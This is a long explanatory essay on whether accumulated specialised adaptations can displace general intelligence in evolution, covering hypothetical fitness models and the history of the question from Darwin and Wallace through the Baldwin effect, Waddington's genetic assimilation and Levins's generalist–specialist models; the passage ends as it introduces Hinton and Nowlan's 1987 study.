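# Can specialised adaptations displace general-purpose abilities in evolution, and what would that say about general intelligence?

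## The argument and the conditions it depends on

Much of what animals do relies on special-case adaptations, which are inherited traits or behaviours that each solve one recurrent kind of problem and little else. Some of it relies on general-purpose capacities, such as learning or reasoning, which work on many kinds of problem, including new ones. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, give the digging wasp as an example of behaviour that looks reasoned but is inflexible. The wasp goes through a series of actions to measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. If something interrupts her at any point, she has to start again from the beginning.

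Specialised adaptations and general-purpose abilities can serve the same need, and both take resources to build and run. If natural selection keeps adding specialised adaptations, they may come to handle most of the problems an animal meets. A general-purpose ability would then add little, and its benefits may no longer justify the resources it uses. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains for which no inherited solution exists. If the argument holds widely, general intelligence should be rare, and researchers would need to explain why narrower solutions did not displace it in the species that have it.

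Psychologists call a mental mechanism domain-specific if it serves one class of problems and domain-general if it serves many. They also use the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among individuals' scores on different mental tests and is easy to confuse with general intelligence. According to Burkart and colleagues, g typically explains around 40 per cent of the variance in human test performance. They distinguish g from general intelligence in the broad sense and ask how well it estimates that broader ability. The g factor describes differences among members of a species, whereas the argument is about whether the species has a general-purpose capacity at all and whether selection maintains it.

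### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The situations an animal meets recur, and some recur far more often than others.
2. A special-case adaptation does better than the general-purpose capacity on the situation it evolved for.
3. Special-case adaptations accumulate over evolutionary time.
4. The general-purpose capacity has a cost, and the cost does not shrink as its work shrinks.
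5. The capacity earns its benefit only in situations that no special-case adaptation already handles.
6. Therefore, as special-case adaptations accumulate, the benefit of the general-purpose capacity falls, and eventually it falls below the cost.

The argument depends on coverage, the share of the situations an animal meets that its special-case adaptations already handle. Each occurrence of a situation counts separately, so an adaptation to a daily event adds far more coverage than an adaptation to a once-in-a-lifetime event.

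Biologists and psychologists have defended most of these premises separately. Burkart and colleagues summarise a common view of why specialised solutions are superior. On this view, when a problem that affects fitness recurs predictably over long periods, selection favours a genetically based solution because it is on average quick, effortless and efficient, whereas animals have to learn solutions to new problems slowly. *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, a philosophical paper on the same question, adds that a general-purpose mechanism would have had to outperform every competing design, not just cope with our ancestors' problems. According to that paper, work in artificial intelligence suggests that general-purpose mechanisms supplied with domain-specific information might have coped with those problems but would not have outperformed every competing design.

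The argument that specialised adaptations accumulate depends on modularity. In a modular system, selection can add, remove or change a part without upsetting the rest. Burkart and colleagues think vertebrate cognition may have begun as a small set of dedicated modules, with more added as the need arose. They also report that other researchers doubt, on empirical and conceptual grounds, that modular solutions evolve more easily.

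The same review describes two disadvantages of generality. General processes are much less reliable than specialised ones at producing behaviour that raises fitness, since an animal that can learn anything can also learn something useless. They may also need disproportionate amounts of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. It is less clear how far these disadvantages shrink when an animal needs its general abilities less often. A brain region uses energy whether or not it is solving a problem, but an animal that seldom needs to experiment is harmed less often by failed experiments.

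The premise that a general-purpose capacity provides no benefit in situations that specialised adaptations already handle assumes that the two kinds of ability only compete to do the same work. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* describes domain-general mechanisms as manipulating information from various modules to solve novel problems. If that is right, a new specialised adaptation leaves fewer situations for the general-purpose capacity to handle, but may also give it better information for handling the rest. An animal with sharper vision for fruit has less need to learn which fruit is ripe, but it has more information for learning other things about trees. The benefit of generality would still fall as specialised adaptations covered more situations, but more slowly than the argument implies, and with some adaptations it might rise.

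### Displacement, pre-emption and decay

Three different histories can leave an animal without a general-purpose capacity, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Displacement occurs when a general-purpose capacity loses its selective advantage because special-case adaptations have taken over its functions. It requires a population that had the capacity and benefited from it. In pre-emption, the special-case adaptations evolve first and the general capacity never becomes worth evolving. A pre-empted lineage has a long record of narrow solutions, with no ancestors that had the general capacity and no remnants of it. The picture of early vertebrates as bundles of dedicated modules fits pre-emption better, because the modules were there before any general capacity had evolved.

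The Overcoming Bias blog post *General Evolvable Brains* illustrates the logic with the skeleton. Vertebrates do not carry spare bones ready to take on new roles in new environments. The environment was apparently predictable enough for a fixed design to remain nearly adequate, and a more adaptable one would have brought too little benefit to justify its large extra burden. As a result, skeletons change slowly and could fail badly in a sufficiently novel environment. The post then asks whether brains, which are surprisingly flexible in humans, might be a part of the body where generality was worth the extra burden.

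Decay is separate from displacement and comes later. Once an ability no longer gives an advantage, selection may remove it because maintaining it uses resources, or mutations that damage it may build up because they no longer do harm. Either process takes generations, so a population may still learn well long after learning has stopped being an advantage. Decay also has causes unrelated to special-case adaptations. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* describes *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle that loses its brain during its lifetime, although its free-living ancestors kept theirs into adulthood. The most natural reading is that parasitism removed most of the problems the brain had been solving. That explanation does not require a growing stock of narrow solutions, so the loss of an ability does not by itself show that displacement occurred.

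Learning can contribute to its own displacement. It is a form of phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviours in different conditions. Plasticity can influence which inherited traits selection later favours, which is known as the Baldwin effect. Breeding experiments have demonstrated a related process, genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appeared in response to the environment comes to develop without that trigger. When animals survive by learning a behaviour, their lineage persists while selection produces an inherited version, which then replaces some of the learning.

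### A worked example

The premises imply the direction of the change but not its size. Whether a general-purpose capacity ends up reducing fitness overall depends on quantities that nobody has measured for any species. The figures below are hypothetical and only illustrate how the argument works.

Suppose that handling every situation correctly is worth 1 unit of fitness, and that each kind of situation, or case, contributes in proportion to how often it occurs. A general-purpose capacity solves half of the encounters of every kind and costs 0.05. Each special-case adaptation solves its own case completely and costs 0.001. Write *U* for the share of encounters that no special-case adaptation covers. The general-purpose capacity then pays for itself as long as

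0.5 × *U* > 0.05,

which means as long as more than a tenth of encounters are uncovered. An adaptation to a case with frequency *p* pays for itself if *p* > 0.001 when the animal has no general-purpose capacity. If the animal has one, half of those encounters already end well, and the condition becomes 0.5 × *p* > 0.001.

The argument holds in a world where the most common case makes up half of all encounters, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Before any special-case adaptation exists, the general-purpose capacity is worth 0.5. Each adaptation halves that value, to 0.25 with one, 0.125 with two and about 0.063 with three, which still leaves a small net benefit. A fourth reduces it to about 0.031, and the capacity becomes a net burden. Selection would get that far, because the first eight adaptations are worth having even with the general-purpose capacity in place. After eight,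 the capacity is worth only 0.002.

Now suppose a world has 1,000 cases and frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the second case is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The most common case now accounts for only 13 per cent of encounters. It would take about 473 adaptations to make the general-purpose capacity not worth having. But when that capacity is present, only the adaptations to the 66 most common cases bring more benefit than burden. They leave 36 per cent of encounters uncovered, so the general-purpose capacity is still worth 0.18, more than three times the burden it imposes.

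Replacing the general-purpose capacity with the missing 407 adaptations would lower the animal's fitness, so short-sighted selection is not keeping it from an improvement. The animal's net fitness is about 0.70 with the capacity and 66 adaptations. It would be about 0.43 with 473 adaptations and no capacity, because the rare adaptations reduce fitness by more than they add. Special-case adaptations alone can reach at most about 0.60 in this world, with 133 of them.

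The general-purpose capacity also halves what each special-case adaptation can add, because it deals with half of the encounters of every kind. In the world of 1,000 cases, this limits the number of adaptations to 66 instead of 133, which raises the capacity's value from about 0.13 to 0.18. Either value exceeds the capacity's burden of 0.05, because there are so many rare cases. If the capacity solved nine encounters in ten, only the 13 most common cases would justify an adaptation. The premises listed above cover only how special-case adaptations affect the value of the general-purpose capacity, and leave out this reverse effect.

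### What decides the outcome

Changing one number at a time shows which numbers matter. In each row of the table, special-case adaptations have accumulated alongside the general-purpose capacity until adding another would no longer increase fitness.

| World | Cost of each adaptation | Adaptations that pay | Encounters left uncovered | Worth of the general capacity | Its cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
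| Frequencies halve at each rank | 0.001 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.05 | Displaced |
| 1,000 cases, 1/rank | 0.001 | 66 | 36% | 0.18 | 0.05 | Kept |
| 10,000 cases, 1/rank | 0.001 | 51 | 54% | 0.27 | 0.05 | Kept |
| 1,000 cases, 1/rank | 0.0001 | 667 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | Displaced |
| 1,000 cases, 1/rank | 0.001 | 66 | 36% | 0.18 | 0.20 | Displaced |

The argument depends mostly on how many kinds of rare case there are. Handling any one of them adds too little to fitness for selection to favour an adaptation for it, but together they may make up a third or a half of an animal's encounters, and only a general-purpose capacity can benefit from all of them at once. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a paper on how to design an artificial intelligence, gives an example of how numerous individual cases can be. A system that stored the answer to every addition of two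 32-bit numbers separately would need eighteen billion billion entries, while a procedure for adding handles them all. Situations that combine many elements, such as the possible quarrels and alliances in a large social group, multiply in a similar way.

The example also ignores the stakes of each situation. An adaptation for escaping a predator that attacks once a year may benefit an animal more than one for eating a food it finds every morning, so a fuller calculation would rank situations by frequency multiplied by consequence. This ranking shortens the tail wherever the dangerous situations are few and always the same.

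How long the tail is also depends on what counts as one case. A hawk over a meadow and a hawk over a marsh are two cases if the inherited response has to fit the background, but one if it only has to fit the hawk's shape. Selection can exploit any regularity that persists over enough generations, even one as abstract as the tendency of similar things to behave alike. An inherited mechanism tuned to such a broad regularity would cover an enormous number of situations, and it would be hard to say whether it was still a special-case adaptation. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* raises this difficulty. It tentatively proposes that several related selection pressures acting at once might produce relatively general-purpose mechanisms, and concedes that in many evolutionary scenarios there may be no robust line between the specific and the general. The argument about displacement needs at least a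 rough line, because without one the spread of special-case adaptations could also be described as the growth of a general-purpose capacity.

The burden each adaptation imposes determines how rare a case can be and still be covered by one. In the world of 1,000 cases, that burden would have to fall from 0.001 to about 0.00014 before enough adaptations could accumulate to displace the general-purpose capacity. That figure is not absurd, since a small change to an existing reflex may add almost no burden. But the burden need not be energy. Adaptations may interfere with one another, and an animal with several hundred of them needs some way to select the right one at the right moment, so the last adaptation could impose a larger burden than the first.

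The fitness lost by maintaining a general-purpose capacity works in the opposite direction, and here the order of events can decide the result. Suppose that in the same world of 1,000 cases this loss was 0.15. If the capacity evolved first, its benefit alongside 66 special-case adaptations would be 0.18, so selection would keep it. If special-case adaptations had accumulated first, 133 of them would have been worth having, and a general-purpose capacity arriving afterwards would add only about 0.13. It would not spread, even though animals that had it from the start would be slightly fitter (about 0.603 against 0.598). When the loss is between roughly 0.13 and 0.18, special-case adaptations can pre-empt a general-purpose capacity but cannot displace it. Two lineages facing identical problems could therefore end up with quite different minds, and an observer who saw only the specialised one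 might wrongly infer that general ability had no value there.

All of this assumes that the list of situations stays fixed while adaptations to them evolve. If new situations keep arriving, adaptations may never cover enough of them. With the original figures, selection favours the general-purpose capacity whenever more than a tenth of encounters are uncovered, whatever the shape of the tail. Suppose that selection needs a thousand generations to build an adaptation to a new situation. If slightly more than one encounter in 10,000 changes from an old kind to a new one each generation, just over a tenth of encounters at any time will be too recent for an inherited solution. Selection would then maintain the general-purpose capacity even in the world of halving frequencies. Burkart and colleagues report an expectation with the same structure, that general intelligence evolves under social or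 environmental unpredictability. An environment that seems stable over a human lifetime can still change too quickly for specialised adaptations to keep up, because what matters is the rate of change relative to the speed of selection.

### Where the argument comes from

No source found so far states the whole argument, premises and conclusion together, so it should not be attributed to anyone, though its parts are easy to find. Burkart and colleagues come closest. They hold that specialised solutions are reliable and need few resources, whereas general processes are unreliable and need many, and that general processes may therefore face greater obstacles in evolving. This is an argument for pre-emption, meaning that specialised solutions could keep general ones from evolving. They do not claim that accumulating modules erode a general ability an animal already has, and they consider recent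 studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence in mammals.

Yudkowsky's paper on evolution and general intelligence treats the accumulation of non-general systems as the source of the parts from which general intelligence eventually arose, but some of its premises could also support an argument for pre-emption. Yudkowsky writes that evolution has no foresight and builds complexity only where it brings an immediate advantage. It is far more likely to find a thousand separate optimisations than two simultaneous changes that help together but harm separately. An argument for pre-emption could start from there, because a general-purpose capacity that needs several parts at once would arrive after many simple specialists. Yudkowsky also denies that separate subsystems, one for each kind of problem, could ever add up to the breadth of human deliberation. He is discussing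 the design of artificial minds, but if the claim also held for evolved minds, special-case adaptations would always leave some situations uncovered.

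## Instinct and intelligence as rivals, from Cuvier to 1953

Nineteenth-century naturalists treated instinct and intelligence as rivals. By instinct they meant an inherited behaviour that an animal performs well, or nearly well, the first time it tries, as when a spider spins its first web. Most such instincts are special-case adaptations. By intelligence they meant reasoning and learning from experience, which is close to a general-purpose capacity.

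### Cuvier's inverse ratio and Darwin's reply

In *Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin discussed a rule he credited to Cuvier, that the more instinct an animal has, the less intelligence it has. Darwin gave only the surname, but he may well have meant Frédéric Cuvier rather than his more famous brother Georges. Frédéric published an article called "Instinct" in a French dictionary of natural sciences in 1822. Flourens summarised Frédéric's observations on the subject in *De l'instinct et de l'intelligence des animaux*, which reached its second edition in 1845.

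The rule had some appeal for Darwin. He found the instincts of higher animals remarkably few and simple compared with those of lower animals, and he thought humans perhaps had somewhat fewer than their nearest relatives. But he sided with the French naturalist Pouchet, who had argued in 1870 that no such ratio exists. The insects with the most wonderful instincts are also the most intelligent. Fishes and amphibians, the least intelligent vertebrates, have no complex instincts. The beaver, which Darwin considered the mammal most remarkable for its instincts, is highly intelligent.

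These cases compare different kinds of animal, which can hide a trade-off within each kind. Families with larger houses often have larger cars too, although every family has to divide its money between them. Similarly, a lineage with more nervous tissue may have more instinct and more intelligence than its neighbours, even if each addition to one lowers the value of the other. The rankings were also unreliable, because an observer who calls ants intelligent for doing complicated things may only be seeing complicated instincts. Darwin had the same difficulty with an Arctic traveller's sledge dogs, which spread out when they came to thin ice. He could not decide whether they had learned this themselves, copied older dogs or inherited the habit. Pouchet's cases count against a strict inverse ratio across the animal kingdom, but they are weak evidence about displacement, which happens within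 one lineage as its special-case adaptations accumulate.

Darwin kept a weaker version of the rule. He thought it "not improbable" that intelligence and instinct interfere with each other's development to some extent. He suggested that as intellectual powers grow, intricate channels have to connect the various parts of the brain, and each part may then become less able to respond to a particular sensation in a fixed, inherited way. He admitted that little was known about how the brain works.

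In this mechanism, the growth of intelligence weakens instinct, the opposite of displacement. If Darwin was right, a lineage that already had a highly connected brain would less easily evolve new special-case adaptations. The range of situations those adaptations covered would stop growing earlier, and the lineage's general-purpose capacity would be safer than the displacement argument implies.

Darwin also mentioned the philosopher Herbert Spencer's theory that the first intelligence developed as reflexes multiplied and became coordinated. On this theory, general ability grows out of an accumulation of narrow responses. Darwin did not dispute this account of how intelligence began, but he thought the more complex instincts had mostly arisen independently of intelligence.

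### Lapsed intelligence

Other writers of the period thought instinct developed from intelligence. George Henry Lewes, an English philosopher, and George Romanes, a younger associate of Darwin, called this lapsed intelligence. In their view, an animal first works out an action intelligently, then repeats it until it no longer has to think about it. Eventually its descendants perform the action without ever having thought about it. The theory also reached popular natural history. The first chapter of *The Industries of Animals* includes the heading "Instinctive actions originate in reflective actions".

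Darwin accepted that learned actions sometimes become instincts. He wrote that birds on oceanic islands learn to avoid people, and that after several generations the avoidance becomes an instinct. He described such actions as "degraded in character", because the animals no longer perform them through reason or from experience.

The difficulty is that lapsed intelligence required the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which biologists associate with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Practice can make an action such as knitting automatic within one lifetime. But for offspring to be born with the action, the change that practice made in the parent's brain would have to reach the parent's eggs or sperm, in a form that rebuilds the same change in a new brain. Otherwise, each generation would have to learn the action again.

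Darwin believed that acquired habits could be inherited, but he saw that this could not explain some of the most impressive instincts. Worker ants and bees, for example, are sterile, so they have no offspring to inherit their habits. He concluded that most complex instincts came from natural selection acting on small variations in simpler ones. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann went further and argued that changes to the body never reach the reproductive cells.

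If the theory of lapsed intelligence had been correct, instincts could have displaced intelligence much more easily. Repeating an intelligent action would have been enough to turn it into an instinct, even if the instinct's burdens outweighed its benefits. Within a few generations, instincts might have covered every situation common enough to form a habit. Natural selection is slower and retains only instincts whose benefits outweigh their burdens, so rare situations stay uncovered.

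### Wallace's problem

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, raised the opposite difficulty, that humans seemed to have far more general ability than their lives required. He touched on this at the end of an 1869 article on geological time and developed it the following year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. The essay starts from the principle that selection improves a species only as far as it needs to survive against its competitors, and cannot prepare it for the future. He reasoned that if an organ was useless when it first appeared, or is much more developed than its use warrants, something other than selection must have produced it.

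Wallace thought the human brain was such an organ. On a scale that set the average ape brain at 10, he put the average for the peoples he called savages at 26 and for "civilised" people at 32. The few prehistoric skulls then known were not much smaller than modern ones. Yet he believed that the mental life of foraging peoples was closer to an animal's than to a European mathematician's, and wrote that their ways of catching game did not surpass those of jaguars or wolf packs. Since a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them, he argued, selection could have given them only one "a little superior to that of an ape". He inferred that some other power had prepared the brain in advance, much as a breeder works towards a planned improvement.

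Wallace's comparison with jaguars and wolves comes close to the argument about displacement. If narrow skills are enough for hunting and fishing, general reasoning adds little for people who live that way, and selection should not have built a large, energy-intensive brain for it. Wallace also argued that highly developed abstract and aesthetic faculties would be "useless or even hurtful" to foragers because they would interfere with the perceptive faculties on which survival depends. Since humans do have large brains, at least one of the premises must be false. Wallace concluded that selection alone had not produced the human brain, while his critics rejected his assumption that foragers had so little use for it.

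Much of his evidence was worthless. He relied on the racial rankings of his time, and he asserted that foraging peoples had no words for abstract ideas and could not reason about anything beyond their senses. But his observation that people can learn things their ancestors never needed to know does not depend on those claims. Darwin had similarly thought that three Fuegians he met on HMS *Beagle*, who had lived in England for some years, closely resembled Europeans in most of their mental faculties. The ability to do advanced mathematics must have existed before anyone did any, and that still needs an explanation.

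The American philosopher Chauncey Wright gave the fullest reply in 1870. His *Limits of Natural Selection* argued that Wallace had overlooked language. Animals pass from a sign to whatever it suggests, but a speaker also has to turn back from the idea to the sign and consider how to use it. Wright compared this reversal to repeating the words of a sentence backwards. The smallest proficiency in language might therefore need more brain power than the greatest in anything else. If so, most of the human brain's extra size goes to something that every human society uses daily, and a philosopher's abilities are a small further step. Wright thought that step came mainly from more persistent use of faculties that everyone has, and from what civilisation passes on outside the body.

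Wright also argued that abilities beyond an animal's needs may be incidental to abilities it does need. An animal that sucks up liquid uses the same physical principle as a pump, but nobody would say it has a faculty prepared in advance for pumping. Wallace himself had reported that some birds with little variety of song in the wild learn to sing much better from other species in captivity. Unused capacity therefore occurs in animals for which Wallace proposed no special guidance. *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, which discussed the collection containing Wallace's essay, also dismissed his claim about the oversized brain.

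These replies removed the need for a guiding power but did not show what had happened. Wright conceded that nobody knew how much brain the simplest use of language requires, and biologists still propose answers to Wallace. If general reasoning was a by-product of the brain that language needed, it would be harder to displace, because the benefits of language would offset most of the burden of maintaining it. Specialised adaptations for finding food or avoiding predators could accumulate without making the large brain a burden, because they would not replace language.

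The two men also disagreed about body hair, a case of displacement in reverse, in which a general ability to make things had replaced a specialised adaptation. Wallace thought selection could not explain why humans have bare backs, since even people who wore almost nothing else covered their backs against the cold and rain. Wright asked why selection should restore a protection that people had already made for themselves. Wallace accepted the principle elsewhere in the same book, where he argued that once the intellect had passed a certain low stage, selection would no longer change the human body to any important extent.

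### How learning can guide selection

Biologists who rejected the inheritance of acquired habits still had to explain why so many instincts resemble learned habits. In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn published similar answers. Baldwin called the process organic selection. Some scientists credit Douglas Spalding with the idea as early as 1873.

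1. A population enters a new environment, or its old environment changes quickly.
2. Animals that can adjust by learning survive and breed, and many of the others die.
3. The offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, so each generation has to learn it again.
4. Meanwhile, hereditary variation continues to arise. By chance, some animals are born with a tendency towards the behaviour that the rest have to learn.
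5. These animals perform the behaviour sooner or more reliably, and they leave more offspring.
6. After many generations, most of the population performs the behaviour with little or no learning.

Suppose a new species of snake reaches an island. Enough young birds learn to avoid it for the population to survive. A few happen to be born nervous of long, thin, moving things, and they learn after one fright instead of three. Their descendants become more common. A later observer might conclude that the birds had inherited their ancestors' experience, although nothing a bird learned was passed on through its eggs.

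Learning gives the population time to evolve and determines the way of life that later variations have to fit. If birds learn to feed in shallow water, longer legs become useful to their descendants. Baldwin's account therefore covered changes in bodies as well as behaviour, and it included adjustments that individuals make in their bodies, in their nervous systems and through conscious choice.

The fifth step works only if learning is imperfect. If every bird learned to avoid the snake immediately and without risk, a bird born with the fear would have no advantage. Learning therefore keeps the population alive but weakens selection for the inherited fear. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr objected that the theory simply assumes rigid behaviour to be better than flexible behaviour. The displacement argument makes the same assumption, which is plausible for a predator that always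 looks the same but much less plausible for a food supply that changes from year to year.

Mayr also pointed out that genes control how far an individual can modify itself. The survivors in the second step are the better learners, so if their advantage is partly hereditary, the population first becomes better at learning. In 2007 the evolutionary ecologist Erika Crispo distinguished the Baldwin effect, which may increase plasticity, from genetic assimilation, which reduces it. Organic selection can therefore strengthen a general capacity to learn before it replaces any particular learned behaviour with an inherited one, and the six steps do not guarantee that this replacement will follow.

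The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the process its present name in a 1953 paper, *The Baldwin Effect*. He had helped to build the modern synthesis, the theory that combined natural selection with genetics, and he accepted that the effect was consistent with it. But he doubted that it happened very often, or that anyone could prove it had happened. He also thought the idea was no longer needed. In the 1890s it had seemed to reconcile Darwin's followers with Lamarck's, but genetics had since thoroughly ruled out the stronger Lamarckian claims.

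Simpson's doubt about proof is hard to overcome with historical evidence. Once it has evolved, an instinct that began as a learned habit looks the same as one that selection built without help from learning. Only the earlier stage differs, and behaviour rarely leaves a record. Simpson had a low opinion of the idea, but Julian Huxley, another architect of the synthesis, had complained in 1942 that evolutionists neglected it. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan revived interest with a computer simulation showing that learning can speed up evolution.

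### Waddington's fruit flies

In the same year as Simpson's paper, the British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington published an experiment in which a response to the environment became hereditary. The wings of *Drosophila* fruit flies normally have small crossveins that connect the long veins. When Waddington gave developing flies a heat shock, about 40 per cent grew up without crossveins. He bred from these flies, gave their offspring the same shock, and repeated this for several generations. Eventually some flies developed crossveinless wings without the heat shock. In a similar experiment he exposed embryos to ether vapour, and some developed a second thorax. After about 20 generations of selection, some flies developed the second thorax without the ether.

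Waddington called this genetic assimilation and explained it through what he called canalisation. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. A deep valley keeps the ball on its usual path despite small disturbances, but a heat shock can knock it into a different valley. He thought that selecting the flies that took the new path had deepened the new valley until the ball entered it without a heat shock.

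Other geneticists preferred a simpler explanation: many genes each have a small effect, the crossveins disappear once the combined effect passes a threshold, and heat lowers that threshold. The following figures are hypothetical, except for the starting 40 per cent. Each fly has a genetic score, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Without heat, a fly loses its crossveins if its score is above 90. With heat, a score above 52.5 is enough, so about 40 per cent of the flies lose them.

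| Average genetic score | Crossveinless after heat shock | Crossveinless without heat shock |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (before selection) | 40% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 75 | 99% | 7% |
| 120 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

Selection under heat raises the average because it favours flies with high scores. When the average reaches 75, some flies cross the higher threshold without any heat. The shock only exposed differences between flies that were hidden under normal conditions. Selection then combined the relevant genes, so the flies did not inherit the effect of the shock itself.

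The middle row of the table matters most for displacement. Halfway through, heat changes the outcome for 92 per cent of the flies, up from 40 per cent at the start. The response to heat disappears only later, when nearly every fly loses its crossveins without it. A researcher who stopped when the first flies lost their crossveins without heat could therefore report assimilation in a population whose plasticity had increased.

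The evolutionary biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr thought that Waddington was using his results to support a Lamarckian view, and they insisted that he had merely selected variants already present in his flies. Waddington did not consider himself a Lamarckian, and wrote that his results "could bring little comfort" to anyone who hoped that the environment produces adaptive hereditary changes. He also did not reject the threshold explanation, which he regarded as a children's version of his own idea. In 2017, L. Fanti and colleagues repeated the work with DNA sequencing and traced the wing changes to new mutations, including small deletions and insertions of mobile pieces of DNA that the heat had activated. Selection may therefore have acted on new variants as well as existing ones, but the flies did not pass on an acquired trait in either case.

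The experiments show that one plastic response can become fixed, but not that plasticity in general declines when this happens. Waddington followed particular features of the fly's body, and a fixed wing pattern does not show whether the same flies could still learn or adjust their development to other conditions. Displacement also depends on the replacement being useful and the old capacity being a disadvantage to keep. Lacking crossveins was an advantage only because Waddington chose to breed from flies without them, and the experiments did not test whether keeping the capacity to respond to heat was a disadvantage.

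George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, regarded assimilation as a loss, because an organism that could produce two forms, each in the right conditions, ends up able to produce only one. He saw this as a net reduction in complexity, of little interest for explaining how adaptations arise. His description fits a useful response better than it fits Waddington's flies, in which the heat may simply have disrupted normal development.

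Tiger snakes on islands are closer to the case Williams had in mind. Large heads help them swallow the large prey there. In recently established island populations, the snakes develop larger heads as a plastic response, whereas in older populations the large head is hereditary. A special-case adaptation has apparently replaced a plastic response. How often this happens is uncertain, and in a 2023 study of gene activity, assimilation was rare in adaptation to new environments. The snakes also lost plasticity only in head growth, whereas a general capacity such as learning would have to lose its advantage across many tasks before selection stopped maintaining it.

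## Models of generalists, learning and instinct, from 1968

Waddington's flies and the island snakes show that selection can turn a plastic response into a fixed one, but they don't show when this will happen or how far it will go. Biologists and computer scientists have studied those questions with models in which they set how much learning reduces fitness, or how fast the environment changes, and work out what evolves.

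### One generalist or several specialists

The American ecologist Richard Levins asked when a species should do one thing very well and when it should do several things passably. He introduced the fitness set as a tool for this question in 1962 and returned to it in his 1968 book *Evolution in Changing Environments*.

Suppose a species meets two conditions, wet and dry. Every type of body or behaviour it could produce has one fitness in the wet and another in the dry, so a biologist can plot each type as a point on a graph with those two axes. These points form the fitness set. Levins explained in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that the set's shape depends on how much the conditions differ compared with what one individual can tolerate. If wet and dry are fairly similar, an intermediate type does better than the average of two specialists, and the edge of the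 set bulges outwards. If they are very different, the intermediate type does badly in both, and the edge curves inwards. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) calls the first case a weak trade-off and the second a strong one.

The outcome also depends on the grain of the environment. In a fine-grained environment, each individual meets many patches of both kinds, so its fitness is an average, *p* × *W*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *W*₂, where *p* is the share of wet patches and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the fitness in wet and dry conditions. In a coarse-grained environment, an individual lives in one condition or the other. If whole generations are wet or dry, fitness multiplies across generations, and the long-run growth per generation is *W*₁ᵖ × *W*₂¹⁻ᵖ, where *p* is now the share of wet generations. Failure matters far more in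 a product than in an average, because one generation with zero fitness ends the lineage. Levins treated coarse grain in general as this kind of uncertainty. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prefer to distinguish changes that affect the whole population at once, such as a drought, from those that affect only some individuals.

In the following hypothetical example, wet and dry are equally common.

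| Type | Fitness in wet | Fitness in dry | Both conditions in every life | Whole generations alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Half wet and half dry specialists | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Generalist, weak trade-off | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Generalist, strong trade-off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a weak trade-off, the generalist wins in both columns. With a strong one, it loses to either specialist when every life includes both conditions, and to a mixture of specialists when the conditions alternate between generations. The result also depends on how common each condition is. If seven patches in ten are wet, the wet specialist averages 0.76 and beats even the better generalist. But if seven generations in ten are wet, the wet specialist scores only 0.62 in the long run, and the better generalist remains ahead.

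Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues illustrate the mixture with tadpoles in temporary ponds. A tadpole that stays longer becomes a larger frog, but the pond may dry up first. In their model, waiting until day 32 is better than leaving earlier in every year. Between days 32 and 48, waiting longer helps in wet years and harms in dry ones, and this trade-off is strong from day 34. A genotype that makes some tadpoles leave at 34 days and others at 48 can then do better than any genotype with a single leaving age. This strategy, which biologists call bet-hedging, lets a lineage cope with varied conditions although no individual has a general ability. The drawback is that in every generation some offspring are the wrong type for the conditions.

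Levins compared several models and looked for results they shared, so that his conclusions would not depend on one set of simplifications. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. In his second model, an organism has a fixed amount of fitness to divide among conditions that have nothing in common. If conditions vary only from place to place on a fine grain, it should put all its fitness into the most common one. If they vary over time, it should divide its fitness in proportion to how often each occurs. Both models broadly agree that uncertainty favours breadth, whereas a diverse but dependable environment favours specialists.

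Variety alone therefore does not protect a generalist. But in Levins's model an organism can be only one type, while a brain can hold both a specialised response and a general capacity, as in the worked example earlier. His generalist is also a fixed compromise, whereas a learner can become a wet specialist in wet conditions and a dry specialist in dry ones, and so reach a point on the graph that no fixed type can.

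Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, added learning to a trade-off much like Levins's. Each animal inherits an aptitude *a* between 0 and 1. It finds one food with probability *a*^*q* and the other with probability (1 − *a*)^*q*, so when *q* is above 1 an intermediate aptitude does badly at both. Learning lets the animal shift its aptitude by up to *δ* in either direction, but lowers its score by *c* × *δ*. With *q* = 2, two equally common foods and no learning, a specialist scores 0.5 and an animal born with *a* = 0.5 scores only 0.25. If *δ* = 0.5, the animal born with *a* = 0.5 can learn to find either food every time, and it scores 1 − 0.5*c*. This beats the specialist that doesn't learn whenever *c* is below 1.

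In their simulations the two foods alternated with the seasons. Among animals that could not learn, half specialised on one food and half on the other, while learners evolved an intermediate aptitude from which they could reach either skill. The mathematical version implies that this happens only if animals learn fast enough, relative to the length of a season, to reach both skills. Selection then improves the starting point for learning and stops favouring narrow aptitudes. This is another case of the reverse effect in the worked example, where a general capacity made fewer special-case adaptations worth having.

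### Learning as a route to instinct

Seasons keep changing, so learning stays useful. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) studied a problem that never changes. An inherited solution to it would always be best once it existed, but it was hard to find.

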